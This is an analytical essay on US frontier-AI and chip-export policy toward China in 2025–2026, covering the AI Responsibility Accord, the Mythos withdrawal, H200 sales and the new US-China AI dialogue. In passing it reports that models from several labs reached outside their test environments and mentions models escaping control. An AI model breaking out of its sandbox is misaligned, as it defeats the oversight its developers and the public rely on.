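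- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had reversed the direction it took in June. On 4 October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days.

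The Accord's deadlines came on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by that January date. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, but the auditors will report to the companies' boards, and foreign governments have no role in the process.

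### Did policy vary more between the administrations or within one?

The table sets out American positions at four moments.

| Position | Late 2024 | July 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, with more companies | Voluntary, under a secret framework |
| Duty to report on the largest models | Yes | No | No | No |
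| Government holds back a frontier model | No | No | Yes, one company by order and one by request | Commerce keeps the option |
| Company safety promises | Voluntary | Not a priority | Conditions for individual companies | Voluntary, with auditors and dates |
| International rules on AI risk | Wanted | Unwelcome | Rejected | Rejected, alongside a channel with China for incidents |

The change of president explains the changes in the reporting duty and in the US attitude to international rules, both of which came early in 2025 and have lasted. At the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

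The second Trump administration's policy on frontier models has varied more over its own term than it has differed from Biden's. Biden's officials asked for information and ran voluntary tests, but they never withdrew a commercial model. Trump's officials began by removing requirements, moved in June 2026 to controlling who could use particular models, and by the end of September were relying on the companies' promises. The Accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, which also included outside testing. US policy on frontier models in December 2026 was therefore fairly similar to policy in late 2024, although the most forceful intervention so far came between those dates.

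I think Washington became more interventionist in the spring because the technology had changed, and any government would have reacted to Mythos. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against it. But the change in technology does not explain why Trump abandoned one order and signed another within weeks, or why Commerce then used a different tool ten days later. Nor does it explain why the policy softened to self-policing in September, after the evidence of danger had grown over the summer and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments.

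Instability within a president's term can matter more to a foreign government than the next election. In the earlier example, a government made a concession worth 3 for a five-year deal worth 1 a year, signed with three years left in the term. The deal's expected return was 4, assuming that the current president would keep it and that the successor had an even chance of doing so.

Suppose instead that the administration keeps the deal for a year but has a 20% chance of dropping it in each of the next two. The expected return over its term is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. The successor inherits a live deal with probability 0.64 and keeps it half the time, which adds 0.64 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.64. The total is 3.08, which leaves almost no profit. Even if the successor were certain to keep any surviving deal, the total would be only 3.72, less than the 4 expected from a steady president followed by a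 successor who keeps the deal half the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why signing early in a term is much less of a safeguard if the current administration may change its mind.

Because elections were not the main risk, foreign officials in June 2026 needed to know which US department had the legal power to act more than they needed to follow the opposition party. The White House had asked the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency to design the voluntary framework, but the Commerce Department pulled the models. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, while Commerce had a testing agreement with the same company. A promise about frontier models from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the talks with China, is therefore more reliable if Commerce Secretary Lutnick has agreed to it.

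### How two foreign officials could describe the same record

A sympathetic official could start with the administration's own account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the revocation of Biden's policies, the Action Plan, a December 2025 order against conflicting state laws and the June order as one continuous effort to lead in innovation and cybersecurity. The official could add that Lutnick named cyber, biological and chemical dangers in June 2025, a year before the withdrawal, and that the Accord names the same three. On this reading, Washington left companies alone until a model raised one of those dangers, asked for cooperation first, and restored access after 19 days once it had acceptable terms. It then treated OpenAI roughly the same way.

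A sceptical official would focus on how the government made these decisions. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Commerce acted by private letter, on evidence it did not publish, against a company already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. In February the administration offered the world "sovereign" AI on American technology, but in June it cut off foreigners by nationality. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Senior officials also described the danger inconsistently. In June the CIA director compared AI to nuclear weapons, while in November Trump called it "almost completely good".

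The sympathetic official's view is the better guide to what will alarm Washington, because the list of dangers has hardly changed since June 2025, but the sceptic has the stronger case on how Washington will respond. Within one month the government used an invitation, an order and an informal request, and the Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the order. A foreign ministry or hospital that runs on an American model could prepare for a slow review of the next release, but it could do little with ninety minutes' notice.

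## What do other governments infer from changes in American chip controls?

Foreign governments can learn more about American intentions from a chip rule than from a speech, because the rule costs American companies sales and takes legal effect almost at once. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, used to earn at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue in China. When Washington began requiring licences for more of those sales in April 2025, the company took a $5.5 billion charge, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). An administration would be unlikely to impose that loss on one of America's most valuable companies unless it cared about China's progress in AI.

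The cost has shrunk since then. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the limits of November 2026 could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total sales because so many other customers were waiting for chips. Commerce can also withdraw a rule as quickly as it issues one. A chip rule is therefore good evidence of what an administration wants now, but much weaker evidence of what it will want in a year.

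### The Biden controls and China's first responses

The first large set of controls came out on 7 October 2022 and partly took effect that day, according to the legal news site JD Supra. It restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI and the machines that make those chips. The Biden administration extended the controls in October 2023, as announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export controls. The administration extended them again on 2 December 2024 and added 140 entities to a trade blacklist called the Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

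Sullivan called this policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses and open trade in the rest. He told The Wire China that the policy was partly meant to show Beijing that Washington could escalate but was choosing not to, so that Beijing would retaliate cautiously. He thinks it worked, and calls China's limits on germanium and gallium "quite manageable".

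China first restricted exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) describes American shortages serious enough that some companies rerouted supplies through third countries, so "manageable" may slightly understate the problem.

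Beijing also paid for substitutes. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The first phase dates from 2014, long before the controls, so the fund is not simply a reaction to them. But the size of the third phase suggests that Chinese leaders were not planning for American chips to become freely available again.

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world, in a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers:

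- The United States' 18 closest partners could buy advanced chips almost freely.
- About 120 other countries could import roughly 50,000 each between 2025 and 2027, and more if they met American security conditions.
- China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get practically none.

The middle tier reflected a worry that Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries that they could not buy at home. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* pointed to Malaysia, which had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

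Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it for another 18 months.

### 2025: one chip banned, readmitted and then unwanted

China got no relief from the end of the tier rule. In the same announcement, Commerce warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls. It soon softened this to an alert about the risks of using them. China's Commerce Ministry noted the new wording but said the guidance still undermined what the two sides had just agreed in trade talks in Geneva, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The ministry also warned that anyone who helped carry out the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, as Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips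 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reported. A company in a third country could now face legal trouble with the United States for using Huawei chips, or with China for refusing to use them.

Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within Biden's limits. Commerce stopped its export in April 2025 and had reversed that decision by August. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying it, and Nvidia halted production later that month, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. Lutnick had said on television in July that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. That remark was likely to put off a government that was already trying to reduce its dependence.

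The next exchange was more like a trade. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on its blacklist, and in October Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Each government suspended its measures under the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts.

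### Why did so few H200s reach China?

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20. Beijing had already barred state-funded data centres and technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025). China's foreign ministry responded to Trump's offer by saying only that China valued cooperation with the United States.

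The Commerce Department published the terms for H200 shipments to China in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them: Commerce would review each application individually, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, a third party would test the chips in the United States, and the chips would incur a 25% tariff when passing through the country.

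The number of Nvidia H200 chips that Beijing was reported to allow kept changing. In January it gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy a combined total of more than 400,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). By May Washington had cleared ten companies to buy the chips, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had not delivered any and that buyers had pulled back on guidance from the Chinese government. In July Chinese officials were reportedly planning to approve fewer than 200,000. By early November about 600,000 had accumulated in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

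Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Kress said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies wanted American chips, but their government would not let them have many of the better ones, which is why there were so few of the H200 orders Bessent remarked on. Bessent thought that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules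 allowed.

That refusal is probably the best evidence of how far Beijing trusts an American licence, because it deprived China's own AI companies of computing power they badly needed. Beijing also had other motives. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in December 2025 that regulators were considering making imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, which is ordinary industrial protection. Engadget mentions a fear that chips passing through American territory might come back with hidden vulnerabilities. But a government confident that supplies would continue could have bought H200s for several years while Huawei caught up. Beijing instead let in just enough to ease the shortage at its leading companies without making them dependent on American chips.

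### A new rule three days before a summit

The limits on overseas data centres that Commerce announced on 16 November 2026 took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s, far fewer than a modern training cluster uses. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. Those already above it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), and Commerce will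 decide applications case by case. Commerce exempted systems that only recommend products or content.

The rule could badly hurt Chinese developers. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Investors in China also expected the rule to do harm. Shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% the next day, while shares in China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 9%.

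China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

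It is hard to say whether Washington broke a promise. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a "tacit understanding" that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials said the rule closed a loophole in old restrictions, which such an understanding might allow. They had also been complaining that Chinese rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. The understanding had no public text, so each government could accuse the other of breaking it first.

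China's next move was mild. It could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the December 2024 minerals ban expire. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, hours after Trump had helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, return as head of Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out to VOA that the extension lasts only two months, roughly as long as the tariff truce, and that exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military.

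Beijing sometimes carries out its threats. In August 2026 it responded to a series of American telecommunications restrictions by tightening export controls on drones and penalizing six US entities. Its Commerce Ministry called these measures "overall restrained," according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). Beijing has mostly matched its response to the size of the American action and kept the minerals in reserve.

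### Is the aim fixed, or can China bargain?

Chinese officials and scholars draw two conclusions from this record that are hard to reconcile. The first is that the controls express a fixed aim of containing China, whichever party governs. After the Shenzhen summit, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that the meeting would not alter America's choice of strategic competition, and he warned against "excessive illusions". The second is that the controls are negotiable under Trump. The table compares both conclusions with what Washington did.

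| American action | Does it fit a fixed aim of containment? | Does it fit controls open to bargaining? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden tightened controls in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Yes | No |
| Trump allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 | Only if he wanted to keep China dependent | Yes |
| Washington shelved its rule on subsidiaries when China shelved its rare earth controls | No | Yes |
| Neither president allowed sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | Yes | Partly, since Trump has suggested allowing them in two or three years |
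| Commerce limited overseas access during the truce | Yes | Only if Washington wanted leverage |

People who believe the United States is trying to contain China can explain the H200 sales as a trap. Tom's Hardware reported that American officials hoped limited sales would slow China's drive for independence, and Lutnick had said nearly as much about the H20. But if both selling chips and withholding them count as containment, no American decision could disprove the theory. The record better supports a narrower claim, that the two parties have disagreed less about wanting a lead over China than about how large it should be. Trump's first administration worked to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, Biden expanded this into a full system of controls, and Trump's second administration has withheld the best chips from China. Sullivan told The Wire China that he was surprised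 when Trump moved to shrink the lead.

The size of that lead seems to have been negotiable. Sullivan thinks the administration talked so openly about its need for rare earths that it convinced Beijing that China had the stronger bargaining position. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a suspected chip smuggler to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Holding back a control to protect a negotiation shows the other government that it can gain from negotiating. Chip controls were not a topic at the Beijing summit in May 2026. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's growing self-sufficiency.

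The November rule complicates this account. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes technology threats or takes action against Beijing before meeting its leaders, which would make the rule an opening bid. Domestic politics explains the timing at least as well. Days earlier, Huang had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the suspected smuggler, and senators were accusing Lutnick of failing to stop the smuggling. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University argued that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" had produced a hasty rule.

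If Chen is right, bargaining becomes harder for Beijing, because a concession to Trump may not restrain his departments or Congress. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and several analysts expect them to push for stricter controls. One pending bill would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat as a red line.

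China's behaviour makes sense if its leaders think the controls are partly meant to contain China and partly open to bargaining. They are replacing American chips as though the controls will last, while using minerals and Xi's friendship with Trump to prevent new controls. They extended the minerals suspension in November, which they would have had little reason to do if they saw the controls purely as containment. But they have not let in the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, as they would have if they fully trusted in bargaining.

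### How countries in the middle tier reacted

Governments outside the US-China rivalry objected to the January 2025 rule mainly because it ranked them. It put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier. On the day the rule was announced, two European commissioners said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers, whose country hosts thousands of American troops, said they would press Washington to change the rule.

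The Gulf states responded differently. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so they were used to negotiating for them. In March 2025 the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. On 13 May, the day Commerce dropped the tier rule, Trump was in Riyadh, where Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its latest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Two days later the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

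After the US dropped the rule, the Gulf states still needed licences for the chips under an older requirement. Commerce did not approve exports to Humain and the Emirati company G42 until November 2025, when it allowed each up to 35,000 advanced chips, subject to security conditions. Gulf leaders treated the rule's withdrawal as an opening to negotiate, and their wealth put them in a strong position.

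India, by contrast, had not needed a licence before 2025. The tier rule would have created a limit, and its removal restored India's earlier freedom without requiring anything in return. Indian officials still wanted a written commitment. In February 2025 Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a joint plan for American AI infrastructure in India, and that spring Indian trade negotiators asked for the same access to sensitive technology as Britain, Australia and Japan. A trade framework announced in February 2026 included a promise to increase trade in AI chips. India seems to have been unwilling to rely on the absence of a rule, which is sensible, since the Commerce Department can write a new one at any time.

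The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. About 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The November rule also formally repealed the tier rule, including its system for approving trusted data centres in advance, which is described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

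Malaysia had tried to avoid new American restrictions. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the re-export of American AI chips, and the week before the new rule its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore's government responded to the rule by studying the details and opening discussions with American officials, according to India TV's *China calls new US semiconductor restrictions 'economic coercion' ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Neither government had much choice, because the Commerce Department has said it may add more countries and may restrict imports from those that tolerate evasion.

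India was not on the list. The day after the announcement, Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that he sought closer cooperation on AI. Under Biden's chip rule, a government could look up its tier and quota. Since then, its access to chips has depended much more on its dealings with Trump's officials. This has suited governments with something to offer and made access less predictable for the others.

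### Can Washington keep chips out of the safety talks?

American officials in both administrations have answered Chinese complaints by saying export controls and safety talks are separate. Before the Geneva meeting of May 2024, Biden's team ruled out negotiating over controls. After the New York talks of September 2026, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls had not been on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, gave a broader reassurance on 1 December 2026, saying the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but did insist on a favourable balance of power in Asia. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the Chinese understand this.

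There are good reasons to keep chip controls separate from safety cooperation. If Washington offered chips in exchange for safety cooperation, Beijing would have a reason to withhold cooperation that it might otherwise give for its own sake. Beijing could also take the chips and later break its safety promises, which are harder to verify than a chip delivery.

The record gives the policy some support, because Beijing has generally answered chip controls with economic measures rather than by breaking off security talks. Biden's December 2024 controls came 16 days after he and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. China responded by restricting mineral exports but did not renounce the Lima statement. In November 2026 the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the new rule, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,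 describes it as notably warm. American and Chinese officers were meeting in Shanghai that same week to discuss avoiding accidents at sea. Beijing has broken off security talks because of disputes over Taiwan, suspending military contacts in August 2022 and arms control talks in July 2024.

Keeping chip disputes separate has worked less well inside the AI talks themselves, as the Chinese protest in Geneva showed. In 2026 Beijing placed the new AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It had complained about the Huawei guidance in the same forum a year earlier. Chinese officials can leave chips off the AI agenda and raise them in the next session of the consultations.

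The Trump administration also weakened the separation on its own side. In a speech on 10 November 2026, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later Commerce issued the overseas access rule, which BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed. Bessent was therefore asking China to share its testing methods while running a department behind the latest limits on China's computing power. Guo Shan thought the chip smuggling scandal had probably reduced the chance of safety talks.

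So far the two governments have kept chip controls separate from promises that require little of either side, such as a statement about nuclear weapons or a line for reporting accidents. They have not tried this with a promise that would limit what China's best models can do. If they did, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the promise was a safety measure or another restriction on their technology, and they would probably look first at the Commerce Department's most recent actions.

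## Why did China resume AI talks with the Trump administration, and what does it think they are for?

In May 2026 China agreed to reopen official AI talks with the United States, two years after the only previous round. By early December both governments had confirmed one further exchange, in New York in September, and agreed to create the incident channel. The two governments gave different accounts of most of these steps.

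| Meeting in 2026 | What American officials reported | What Chinese officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Coming talks on a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments, to promote AI's development and improve its governance |
| New York, 20 September | A proposal for an AI incident alert system | "Dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI, an incident channel, and a shared name for the technology | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and an incident channel |
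| Shenzhen, 19 November | Agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions | AI should remain under human control |

### The gap after Geneva

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Trump's administration stayed lukewarm about the AI dialogue, which many people had expected him to restart when he returned to office. The article says the two governments negotiated mostly over chips and computing power. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, they named AI as an area with good prospects for cooperation, but no talks followed, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

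The Fudan researchers date the break in talks to the change of president, when a planned second round did not go ahead. That dating is convenient for Beijing because it leaves out the eight months after Geneva when Biden was still in office and the two sides did not meet again.

Early in 2026, prominent Chinese figures began publicly calling for talks. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official dialogue. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation against catastrophic AI risks. Both appeals appear in AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Neither speaker was setting government policy, but people in their position are unlikely to lobby abroad for something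 Beijing opposes. Both spoke before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, so Chinese interest in talks did not begin with Mythos.

### Beijing, May 2026

American interest in AI talks revived that spring. A week before Trump flew to Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official dialogue on AI, with Bessent leading the US side. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, the governments had three dangers in mind: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave in unintended ways, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the two sides were in contact about the visit.

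Bessent announced the talks on CNBC during the summit. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said, and they would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". In the same answer, he mentioned the jump in ability that had come with Mythos. Trump sounded less sure, telling Fox News it was "a little hard" to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing, and then saying he wanted some.

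Beijing formally confirmed the dialogue only on 19 May, four days after Trump had left, in reply to a reporter's question. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance for the common good. Xinhua's account does not mention a protocol, non-state actors or any particular danger. The White House had still made no formal announcement, and nearly all the detail about the dialogue came from Bessent.

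Beijing's vagueness did not necessarily mean that it disagreed. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and recommended checking the brakes before setting off. The two governments could also easily share the aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists. But Guo's wording did not commit China to anything Bessent had described, and it left Chinese officials free to raise their own topics.

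### What Chinese experts made of the offer

The Chinese commentators in Concordia AI's survey all favoured engagement but differed over how much to attempt. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises that rehearse AI accidents, a shared vocabulary, and a way to communicate about incidents. Among other things, she worried that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

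Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons. China and the United States could bring in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, or turn the principle into detailed rules for assessing risk. Sun considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on red lines.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was more guarded. She wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, and said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

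Cai's condition bears on Bessent's statement, in an interview reported by Reuters, that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then take those to the world. Three research assistants at Cai's centre, writing in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), took this as an ambition to set global norms. They viewed his focus on non-state actors more favourably, as it gave the two governments a threat they could discuss without accusing each other.

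The same researchers treated Bessent's remarks as the first public American admission that China was a peer "capable of standing on equal footing". That is a generous reading, since Bessent also said in the CNBC interview that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

By November Bessent's language had moved closer to what Cai wanted. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he speaks of exchanging best practices for testing models. He was addressing the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes engagement with China, so he may simply have adjusted his tone to the audience.

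### A summer of delays

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the May summit, or by about 10 July. Beijing never confirmed that timetable, and the first exchange came eighteen weeks after the summit.

American officials wanted at least one round devoted to AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Their priority was a joint working group of officials who understood the technology and had authority to negotiate. On 7 September the Chinese government still said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to China.com.cn's *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

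The atmosphere then worsened on 8 September, when the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematic "distillation" (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. China's Commerce Ministry defended distillation as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. Chinese state media denounced the proposal as a ploy to hold China back, partly because Amodei also wanted tighter limits on Chinese access to chips and data centres. Trump rejected the slowdown too, because he wanted to keep America's lead.

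These quarrels came too late to explain why the governments held no talks in June, July or August. Some Americans who took part in the Geneva talks blame the Chinese system, in which several agencies share responsibility for AI. One of them, Seth Center, said China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" did not suit such a new subject, according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese officials could have made a similar complaint about Washington. During the weeks when Bessent expected talks to begin, the Commerce Department was barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models while the White House promoted a voluntary framework.

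### New York, 20 September

The two governments eventually included AI in a round of trade talks in New York, four days before Xi was due in the United States. Xinhua's report, carried by China Daily, had one sentence on AI, at the end.

On 24 September the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the exchange the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times. The ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two countries' leads on AI, according to a state television report cited in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). This settled who spoke for China on AI, a question that had troubled American officials since 2023, but it gave the subject to a vice-premier whose main business was trade.

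Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration scheduled the inaugural talks of the new dialogue for November. The United States therefore counted the New York meeting as preliminary, while China counted it as the first. Neither government presented it as the second round of the Geneva talks, which let both avoid arguing about why those talks had stalled.

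Sun Bingyan of the University of International Relations in Beijing thought AI had become a central part of talks between China and the United States. In ifeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026), Sun said the two sides next needed a framework to separate safety risks from rules on research, and to decide which incidents they had to report to each other. The two sides announced a channel for incidents the next day, but no such framework.

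### The Washington summit and the incident channel

In New York, Bessent had proposed an alert system, and six days later both governments announced the incident channel. Beijing could respond quickly partly because the idea was familiar. In May, Xiao and Cai had both recommended communication about incidents. Fudan University also cites a Brookings Institution analysis that recommended working channels for incident notification and crisis communication. The proposal may have passed through the Track 2 dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua, where Xiao works, although no public document shows this.

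The Chinese and US accounts of the summit matched unusually closely. The Chinese Foreign Ministry reported an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described both in similar terms. The ministry had left out every reference to AI risk in its accounts of the Woodside and Lima summits. Its mention of risk in a statement of what the presidents had agreed is the clearest change in Beijing's public position since Biden left office.

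The US and Chinese accounts differed on what to call the technology. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus. The ministry kept using "artificial intelligence". The White House had reported Beijing's decision not to object as agreement.

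The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that in earlier talks the two sides had discussed notifying each other of incidents that reached the level of national security. Each government would presumably judge for itself when an incident had become that serious.

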